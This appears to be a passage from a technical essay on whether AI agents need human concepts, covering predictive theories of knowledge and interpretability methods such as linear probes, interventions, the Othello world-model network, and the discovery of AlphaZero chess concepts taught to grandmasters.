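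Other concepts are harder to translate. "There are seven chairs in this room" can be restated as a prediction about the result of counting them, but "There is no largest prime number" doesn't correspond to a prediction of any particular sensation. Sutton sets mathematics aside because it is true in any world and so isn't knowledge about this one. That limit is reasonable, but it means his thesis doesn't cover AlphaProof, the main example in the 2025 chapter. AlphaProof can predict whether its proof checker will accept a proof, but if the checker had a bug, that prediction could be correct even though the theorem was false.

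Historical facts raise a similar difficulty. "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066" supports predictions about what someone would read in a chronicle or a textbook. If every surviving record had the wrong year, those predictions would still succeed even though the statement was false, because they concern the evidence for the battle rather than the battle itself. Sutton admits there is "quite a gap" between facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris and predictions such as a pixel turning blue in three steps. Ring says only that it is "not inconceivable" that predictions could represent mathematical and historical facts.

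Predicting what people will do after a promise leaves out the obligation the promise creates. Suppose the health assistant's user promises a friend to go to the gym on Thursday. The assistant can predict that the user will probably go, but it might predict the same of someone who had only planned to. It can also predict that the friend would be annoyed if the user stayed at home. This comes closer to capturing the obligation, but the user would still have made a promise even if the friend were too forgiving to be annoyed.

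None of these examples rules out an experiential agent using the concept. An assistant that distinguished promises from plans would probably predict its user's behaviour and conversations better, and could learn the distinction for that reason. The examples do count against the stronger claim that the meaning of every concept consists entirely of predictions.

### Carnap's unfinished translation

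Philosophers have tried something similar before. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked what he called reductionism, the view that every meaningful statement is equivalent to some logical construction out of terms for immediate experience. Rudolf Carnap had made the most serious attempt to carry this out. The radical version aimed to translate discourse into a language of sense data "statement by statement", as Stefanie Rocknak explains, quoting Quine. Quine credited Carnap with ingenious definitions of many sensory concepts, but found that his translations of even the simplest statements about the physical world were only sketches.

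Quine thought that more work would not have fixed the failure. He held that we test statements about the world against evidence as a group, so a surprising observation rarely shows which of them is wrong. If the vacuum cleaner detects no bump on its third step, there may be no wall, its wheels may have slipped, or its bumper may be broken. "There is a wall ahead" predicts a bump only in combination with many other assumptions, so no fixed list of predictions has the same meaning as that statement.

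This is a strong objection to Ring, who proposes that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own sensations and actions. It is less of a problem for the engineering, because a robot only needs predictions good enough to act on, not a definition of "wall" that holds in every possible case. Ring's design even resembles Quine's picture in that the agent's state includes every current prediction, so one unexpected observation can change many predictions together. The agent could still learn that a wall usually means a bump, and later learn that polished floors and broken bumpers are exceptions.

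The objection also applies to inferring a wall from a prediction, not to the prediction itself. "If I drive forward, my bumper will register a hit" is false if the bumper is broken. The objection leaves a weaker thesis, that agents can check and correct their knowledge through predictions. That thesis is compatible with an agent using the concept of a wall.

### Where symbols get their meaning

A different philosophical problem, the symbol grounding problem, favours Sutton's position. If someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, each definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. A computer that stores "pillow" and "soft" as symbols linked by rules seems to be in the same position, since the symbols have meaning for the programmer but perhaps none for the machine.

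Ring's example is CYC, a very large database of facts that people entered by hand. CYC's developers asked visitors to its website to confirm statements that the system could not settle, such as "Most canes are heavier than most bed pillows". Anyone who has picked up a cane and a pillow can answer that without having read it anywhere. On the predictive account, knowing that pillows are light means expecting little resistance when lifting one, and this expectation connects the symbol to something outside the database.

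It is less clear that the connection amounts to meaning. *Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) analyses general value functions using semiotics, the study of signs. It concludes that the predictions provide sensation and perception but lack a third component, generality, and so have no meaning on their own. It suggests using predictions to build models of the environment as a remedy. A model of "open the door" may be a step in that direction, since it predicts what would follow in any situation where the option can start. Whether that is enough depends on what meaning requires, and an experiment with robots is unlikely to settle that question.

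The grounding problem gives designers a reason to connect human terms to sensations and actions, but no reason to remove those terms.

### When an accurate prediction is not knowledge

Even if knowledge is prediction, a more accurate prediction is not always better knowledge. Kearney and Pilarski found an example in data from a person controlling a robotic arm. They trained two general value functions to predict the angle of the elbow over roughly the next two and a half seconds. One function's output rose and fell before the angle did. The other's had the smaller error, although it only followed the current angle and predicted nothing.

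Kearney and Pilarski compare this with a well-known puzzle about knowledge. A driver passes through countryside full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true, but only by luck. In the same way, a robot that guessed 0.81 at random would be exactly right whenever a wall happened to be three steps away. Testing the robot in more places would expose the guess, but it can't visit every possible situation, and Kearney and Pilarski point out that nothing in the world determines which situations should count.

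The error can spread when one prediction depends on another. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) placed an agent in a square pen in the video game Minecraft and trained it to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One version used the camera image, while the other had only a single constant input, so it could do little more than report a touch that was already happening. An error measure the agent could calculate itself was lower for the second version. But when they used each version to train further predictions, about walls to the left and right, those built on the second version were badly wrong, and the agent's own error measure barely showed it.

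Kearney and colleagues propose that researchers also examine whether a prediction relies on relevant inputs. This would catch the version with a constant input, and it keeps the main idea of the predictive account but no longer treats accuracy as the only standard. It also weakens the hope, behind Silver and Sutton's argument, that contact with the world will correct an agent's mistakes. An agent corrects only the errors its measurements reveal, and someone has to choose those measurements or design a way for the agent to choose them.

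### The difference that remains

In these cases, an agent can reason about experience without giving up human concepts, because hallways, heart rates and English replies can all be part of an experiential plan. Silver and Sutton's wording allows for this, since they object to reasoning "solely" in human terms.

Agents still differ in what can show them that a thought was wrong. A health assistant might write in English, "An evening walk will help her sleep", and later revise its view because the user slept badly. It reasons about experience, although all its words are human. Another assistant could reason in vectors no one can read, but if its developers have trained it only to match a doctor's ratings of its advice, it has no way to discover that the doctor is mistaken. Silver and Sutton's main complaint applies more to the second assistant, because human judgement limits it more.

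Correction by experience can also change what a human word stands for inside an agent. The first assistant might begin with the ordinary meaning of "tired". If low step counts predicted the user's sleep better than yawns or complaints did, training could gradually tie the word to step counts. The assistant would still write "tired", and its plans might even improve, but it would no longer apply the word to a user who was exhausted after a long walk. It might also stop distinguishing tiredness from boredom if the difference didn't affect its reward. A person who read only the assistant's sentences could easily miss both changes.

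## When an internal state counts as representing a concept

An assistant can write "tired" while its plans depend only on step counts, so its sentences are weak evidence about its concepts. Researchers look for concepts in the network's activations instead, and they define "concept" in at least three ways.

### Three definitions of a concept

In chess research, a concept is often a function that a person defines on the network's input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a score, such as a measure of how freely a side's pieces can move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses functions that return one of several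 classes. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, "number of empty targets" maps each board to one, two, three or four.

This definition is easy to test because a program can label a hundred thousand positions automatically. But it is so permissive that "the number of pawns is prime" counts as a concept, though no player needs it. The definition also leaves out ideas that nobody can write down as a function, such as a grandmaster's idea of king safety, which a chess program's formula only approximates.

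Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Someone who learns what a beak is, for example, can use the concept to identify birds. They test for this by transfer, checking whether a concept helps another agent solve a task. Their definition excludes whether the number of pawns is prime, and includes useful distinctions that nobody has named. However, the test's result depends on the learner, since a weak player might gain nothing from a concept that helps a strong one.

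A third definition treats a concept as a direction in activation space. A layer with 500 units produces 500 numbers, called activations, which specify a point in a 500-dimensional space. Moving in one direction means raising some activations and lowering others in fixed proportions. The network represents "exposed king" if positions with an exposed king lie further along some direction than other positions. This definition places the concept inside the network, but it leaves out anything the network stores in another form. A direction also has no meaning until someone connects it to something outside the network.

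Most experiments combine these definitions. A person defines a function, and the researchers then look for a direction that matches it.

### Present, readable and used

Saying that a network represents a concept can mean, from the weakest claim to the strongest, that the information is present in its activations, that a simple probe can read it, or that the network uses it.

Information about a concept is often trivially present in an internal state. A chess position determines whether a player has both bishops, so any layer that preserves the position also preserves that fact. McGrath and colleagues point out that a layer can lose information about the input but never add any. They compare this to an encrypted image, which contains all the information in the original although nobody can see the picture in it.

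If a simple probe can read the concept, the network has put the information in a more accessible form, but later layers might not use it. The earlier definition of an internal representation also requires that the network use the information, which a probe cannot establish.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no concept, it then converts the total into a probability:

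p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here the z's are the network's activations, and the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the robot vacuum cleaner's network represents being in a doorway. The researcher drives the robot around the flat, records the activations and labels each moment "doorway" or "not doorway". Training then adjusts the w's and b to make the probe's output match the labels, while the robot's network stays fixed.

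With only two units, training might give weights of 2 and −1 and set b to −1. If the activations are 1.2 and 0.4, the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, the total is −1.2 and the probability is about 0.23. The researcher would count the first moment as a doorway and the second as somewhere else, and would test the probe on moments that were not used in training.

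The weights also define the direction in which the probe's "doorway" probability rises fastest, which is a two-unit increase in the first activation for every one-unit decrease in the second.

### Why accuracy needs a baseline

If a robot spends only a tenth of its time in doorways, a doorway probe that is right 90 per cent of the time does no better than always answering "not doorway". Bush and colleagues had this problem in Sokoban, where the agent never visits many of the squares, so they used a score that gives each class equal weight.

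The raw input is another baseline. Doorways might be easy to recognise from the robot's camera image, in which case a probe trained on the image would do as well as one trained on the activations. Bush and colleagues include this comparison, as do McGrath and colleagues. Researchers also train probes on networks with random weights, which can preserve a surprising amount of information about their inputs.

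A flexible probe may also memorise its examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore trained probes on random labels, which the probes could learn only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95 per cent on real labels and 60 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points, which makes it better evidence than a probe that scores 97 and 92, with a selectivity of only 5 points.

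*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, takes high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a random network replaced the trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. For instance, a network that keeps words easy to tell apart could make random labels for those words easier to learn.

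Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov (2021) reports in the review *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones, but also describes an argument for using the most complex probe available. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a powerful probe better estimates whether information is present, while a simple one tests whether it is easy to read.

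### Testing use by intervention

McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but they acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. Belinkov describes two experiments that illustrate this limit. In one, probes could detect a property of sentences even in networks whose training task did not require it. In the other, researchers removed grammatical information from a language model's activations, and the model's performance did not always drop much, even when probes had detected that information accurately.

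An intervention tests more directly whether the network uses a representation. With the doorway probe, a researcher could add 1.2 to the first activation (0.3) and subtract 0.6 from the second (0.8), which would raise the probe's probability from 0.23 to about 0.86. If the robot normally slows down in doorways and now slows down in the middle of a room, its network probably uses that direction to control its speed. The effect should match the concept, because a large enough change to the activations could disrupt almost any behaviour.

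A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. The network may carry the same information along another direction, and a newly trained probe might find it there.

### The Othello network

The best-known application of these methods is to a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network's input did not include the board or the rules, and it was trained only to predict the next move. It received no reward for winning, so it is not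 a reinforcement learning agent.

After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Li and colleagues then trained another network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on test games that began with that move, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

Li and colleagues next trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent, only moderately better than the 27 per cent on a random network. A nonlinear probe, with an extra layer of units, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, but the same kind of probe never got below 25 per cent on a random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board, but not in a simple linear form.

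They also tested whether the network used this information. They changed its activations until the probe decoded a board with one square altered, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, versus 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. In their comparison, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels and about 75 per cent with black, white and empty. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations also changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.10 errors per position instead of 2.72.

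Arithmetic shows why the labels mattered. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1. No weighted sum of m and t can separate black from white in all four cases, so a linear probe would fail even if the network stored both numbers perfectly, whereas a nonlinear probe can multiply them. Roughly 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a linear probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time. This is close to the accuracy Nanda and colleagues found.

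*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar improvement with the new labels and finds that a linear probe works even on a one-layer network.

The same problem could arise with a reinforcement learning agent. A researcher who probed only for "black" and "white" might conclude that the agent had no simple concept of who owned each disc, when the probe had just used the wrong labels. AlphaZero avoids this particular problem because its input always shows the board from the side of the player to move. But a researcher who tries enough new labels may find some that work by chance. The "mine" and "yours" labels are convincing because they also predicted the results of interventions.

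Late in the game, however, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing its board representation still changed its late-game predictions, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that it combines several methods, including shortcuts that don't need the full board.

### When a network has learned a world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) turn these methods into a definition. They use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state of the world, a narrower sense than in most research on planning, and leave predictions about actions to later work.

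Their example is also a robot vacuum cleaner. Its camera turns a living room into an image, and its network turns the image into motor commands. The network contains a world model if a simple function can recover the robot's position on a floor plan from its activations. Written as a formula, the condition is:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here w is the real room, α is the camera, f₁ is the first part of the network and g is the probe. The function φ goes directly from the room to the floor plan, as a person drawing the plan would. Both φ and g must be simple, or almost any network would qualify. Further conditions rule out uninteresting cases:

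- A world model is learned only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. A robot whose sensors already report its coordinates would not meet this condition.
- It is emergent only if no equally simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to announce the robot's position would fail, because its task requires that information.
- It is causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output as predicted. It is causally complete if it determines the whole output.

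A model may also be local, meaning that it works only in some situations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think local models may be the best that researchers can expect to find in general-purpose systems.

The condition that a model be learned is harder to meet than it looks, because counts of which words appear near each other already roughly encode facts, such as which city is a country's capital, in linear form. Finding geographic facts in a language model therefore doesn't show that the network learned a model of geography.

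In the Othello network, a linear function can read which squares are occupied directly from the input list of moves. Who owns each disc depends on every earlier capture, so disc ownership is a much better example of something the network learned. The interventions show that the board representation affects the network's output, but the late-game shortcuts suggest that the output does not depend on that representation alone.

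The definition sensibly excludes a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of positions. It also depends heavily on what counts as simple. The Othello network seemed to have no model of black and white discs when tested with linear probes, but nonlinear probes revealed one. For the real world, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that φ could be any function a person can understand, and admit that this is vague. An agent that had an accurate model and used it well might therefore fail the test because the model was in unfamiliar terms and people could not describe it.

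### Understanding without human terms

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a philosophical account that depends less on human descriptions. A system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorising it, and the system can derive the property from the model. Stable "bridge principles" must also connect the model to the thing it represents. In Othello, one such principle is that each symbol in the list of moves always stands for the same square. In this sense, understanding comes in degrees and doesn't require words or consciousness.

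Freeborn illustrates the difference between memorising and understanding with a network that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 110 + 5 = 2. It trained on 60 per cent of the possible pairs and soon answered almost all of them correctly, but it did badly on the rest for a long time before its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. By then, its outputs showed a compact pattern consistent with a general rule for addition.

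The Othello network also qualifies. Freeborn treats the probe as the researcher's tool rather than part of the network, so the network would understand the board even if nobody had found a way to read it. This separates an agent's understanding from people's ability to follow it. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg does not fully separate the two.

Freeborn also proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that deep learning systems often understand parts of a subject, but through a patchwork of local rules expressed in variables that fit the subject poorly. In one of his examples, a network learned to predict where Mars would appear in the sky on a given date, but the two curves it learned did not describe an orbit. A second version estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of about 0.093.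 But this version had Kepler's geometry built in, so people had already supplied the idea of an ellipse.

Freeborn's four small examples cannot show how common fractured understanding is, though he also cites research on larger systems. His use of Othello as a mild case of poorly fitting variables is less convincing, because the mismatch came from the labels the researchers first chose. The rules treat both colours alike, so "mine" and "yours" suit the task of finding legal moves better than "black" and "white" do.

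### Objections to probing

A probe can find only concepts that someone has chosen to look for. A hundred successful probes on a chess program would not show how much of the program's knowledge they cover. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and Schut and colleagues complain that most research looks only at knowledge people and machines share. Researchers can instead search the activations for patterns, but then they have to work out what the patterns mean.

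Correlated concepts cause another difficulty. Suppose that "in a doorway" and "walls close on both sides" are either both true or both false in 95 per cent of the robot's recorded moments. A probe that detects only the walls would score 95 per cent on doorways. An intervention might not expose the mistake, because a robot that slows down between close walls would respond as predicted for a doorway. The researcher would need cases where only one of the concepts applies, such as a narrow corridor. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions, as one would expect if some sets separate related concepts better than others.

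Linear probes have found many complex concepts in practice, but Schut and colleagues call the assumption that concepts are represented linearly a strong one and accept that they may miss some concepts by making it. Whether a representation is linear can depend on how people describe it. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose activation is the square of a distance. That unit represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law.

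In a large layer, a linear probe may find a pattern that the network never uses. Each AlphaZero layer that McGrath and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations, and they trained each probe on at most 100,000 positions, so they penalised large weights to make the probes less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Bush and colleagues, who found planned moves in a Sokoban agent, used probes with as few as 160 parameters.

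Separate probes can also hide how concepts are related. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) notes that linear probes do not separate overlapping features. The usual Othello probes learn a different direction for each combination of square and owner, so they treat "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that these directions share a structure in which squares and owners are distinct components. Without that analysis, 64 accurate probes would not reveal whether the network had one general concept of "mine" or 64 separate ones.

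## Human and unfamiliar chess concepts in AlphaZero

Unlike the Othello network, which learned which moves are legal, AlphaZero had to learn which moves are good. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games, openings, piece values or strategic advice, so any human chess concepts in its activations cannot have come from human examples. It went on to beat top human players and the best earlier chess programs.

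### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its policy gives each of White's twenty opening moves a probability of about 5 per cent. The program then plays against itself. Before each move, its tree search runs 800 simulations and produces a new set of probabilities based on how often it explored each move. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that the move wins a rook and explores it in 480 of the 800 simulations. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 60 per cent, and its value for the position towards the game's result. The improved network guides later searches, which produce better games to learn from.

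McGrath and colleagues trained an AlphaZero network for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions, and studied copies saved during training. The training procedure does not reward the network for evaluating positions as a person would.

### Looking for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues took 93 human concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions with formulas its programmers wrote. These concepts include king safety, threats, space and mobility, and some are separate versions for each side and each phase of the game. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, mostly narrower ones, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once or whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn.

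They then trained a linear probe for every concept, at each of the 20 layers in the main body of the network and at many stages of training. The positions came from human games, which kept the test the same while AlphaZero's own play changed. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success with r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

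Suppose three positions have true scores of 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 2, for every position would give 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect probe.

McGrath and colleagues reported in their preprint that, from 64,000 training steps onwards, probes applied after ten layers could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also accurately detect checks, chances to capture the queen and threats of immediate checkmate. The results were similar when the researchers trained AlphaZero a second time from different random weights.

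Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, and then became much easier. AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability it gave to four standard replies to White's most common first move rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple formula that predicted AlphaZero's value from six Stockfish scores. Material (the total worth of each side's pieces) and space helped predict the value after only 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became useful after 8,000 steps and much more useful from 32,000. When the formula used only the number of each kind of piece, the implied worth of each piece settled close to the values taught to beginners.

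Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, compared games between different versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His account fits the order in which the concepts began to predict the network's value estimate.

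### What the probes missed

Concepts involving pawns were the hardest to read from AlphaZero's activations. One was the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their only bishop, which matters because those pawns can block the bishop. A few concepts had scores close to zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their method partly explains the low scores. They penalised probes for using many activations, and information about pawns may be spread over more of the network because there are usually more pawns than other types of piece.

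McGrath and colleagues found a clearer explanation for some errors by examining the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 cases where the probe favoured White too strongly, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search follows such exchanges to the end, so its formula does not need to account for them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the moves that would follow. Because the two programs divide the work differently between evaluation and search, the human formula written for Stockfish described AlphaZero's evaluation poorly.

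A high score may still reflect a correlated concept, and McGrath and colleagues point out that changing the position is not always a good way to check for this. Suppose a queen shields its king from attack. An experimenter who moves the queen to safety also puts the king in check, and cannot then tell which change affected the network. McGrath and colleagues also give no threshold at which a concept counts as present. A low score for "threats" could mean that the network does not detect the threats or that it evaluates their seriousness differently from Stockfish.

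The later layers were the least understood. The accuracy of linear probes typically rose over the first ten layers and then stopped improving. For threats and some measures of material, it peaked early and then fell sharply, so the network may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that linear probes can't detect. McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using human labels. They could interpret some of the early patterns, such as squares that bishops could reach, but most of the later ones remained unexplained.

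Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in another grandmaster-level chess network, with 270 million parameters. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The accuracy figures alone don't establish this, because a network that discarded a human concept after using it would show the same decline.

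### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Looking for human concepts in a network cannot reveal what else the network has learned. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find some of this other knowledge and teach it to people. They call human knowledge H and machine knowledge M. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains the concepts that McGrath and colleagues found. Schut and colleagues instead searched for concepts in M − H, the knowledge that only machines have. Their best-known example of such knowledge is Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

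Schut and colleagues began their search with two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. They kept positions where the two versions chose different moves, because these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that could explain its choice. For a static concept, which is present in a single position, they could use positions that people had labelled. They did this only to check the method. Their real interest was in dynamic concepts, which motivate a sequence of moves, and for these AlphaZero's own search took the place of human labels. In each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with lines that it had considered but rated lower. They looked for a list of weights,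 v, that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the list after t moves of a worse one. The dot stands for a weighted sum, as in a linear probe. The quantity minimised is the L1 norm, and keeping it small tends to set most weights to zero. This fits their definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

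A network with three units shows how the method chooses weights. Weights of zero would satisfy the inequality, so this example requires the preferred line to score at least 1 point higher. After one move, the preferred line's activations exceed those of the worse line by 0.5, 0 and 0.2. After two moves, the differences are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. Weights of (2, 0, 0) give a gap of exactly 1 after each move. Weights of (1.8, 0, 1) also meet the requirement, but their L1 norm is 2.8 instead of 2, so the method selects the first set, which gives two of the three units zero weight.

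### Teaching another network

Many of these directions were of little use because they represented familiar concepts or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions where the same direction separated the preferred line from a worse one, and called these the concept's prototypes.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. It was trained to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and then tested on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

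A weak student might improve by studying any of a stronger player's moves, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. In the paper's examples, a student given 50 passes through a small set of prototypes reached a level on the concept that AlphaZero had reached only after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play.

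However, the students who studied prototypes also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned must have been useful well beyond the concept. Some of their advantage may have come from the prototypes being especially instructive.

### Testing whether a concept is new

To decide where to look, Schut and colleagues had compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They fed 17,184 positions from each source into AlphaZero's network and measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they cover. For example, the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the first two. In the last layer before the network divides into policy and value, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In a later layer that feeds the policy, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions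 had almost equal ranks, 728 and 730, so more varied input does not seem to explain the difference.

They then scored each concept that had passed the teaching test. They tried to rebuild its direction from a fixed number of the main directions in human games, and again from the same number in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.22, the novelty would be 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they used. This requirement removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of a thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

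The novelty score compares the patterns that arise in both sets of games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. This is narrower than the name suggests, because the score does not measure what human players know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely play it because they think it is too risky, and their games would then contain little trace of it.

The teaching test would also have excluded any concept that the student network could not learn from a small set of examples, even if AlphaZero relied on it. The remaining concepts are the ones people had the best chance of learning, so they are a poor guide to how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

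### Two surprising moves

In one prototype, White has a queen and rooks near Black's poorly protected king. Most players would capture a pawn on that side of the board with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1, on White's back row, and begins to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black several moves to organise a defence, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They loosely describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

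A second example shows the structure of AlphaZero's plan more clearly. Early in a game, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero would first move it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to e3, so the detour seems only to give Black a free move.

A few moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up White's queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. White still comes out ahead because Black's pawn move has weakened the protection around Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but it was unusual to spend two bishop moves preparing a sacrifice that brings no immediate win.

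### The grandmaster experiment

Schut and colleagues tested 13 of the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts that none of the others saw.

In the first phase, the players solved four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase, and never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

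| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16.) Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The player who missed the bishop move to g5 improved from zero to two correct answers out of four on that concept.

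The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called individual ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one described the puzzles as "very complicated". They could also explain some of the moves after seeing them. One player wrote that a quiet queen move was useful because it kept an enemy knight off a good square, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance.

Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They compare each player only with that player's own earlier score and describe no control group. A useful control group would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles between the two tests, as some of the student networks had trained on random positions. Without one, the gains could come partly from easier puzzles in the third phase. The players may also have just learned to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one.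 Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that world-class players are harder to influence in this way because they already look for such moves.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the players gained 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, and any gains and losses that fit both this total and the split of eight, three and two give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, but this calculation treats the concepts as independent when only four people produced all the scores. If studying the solutions had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve one time in sixteen.

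The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that very strong players can learn to predict more of AlphaZero's moves from a few examples. It is much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the method had found.

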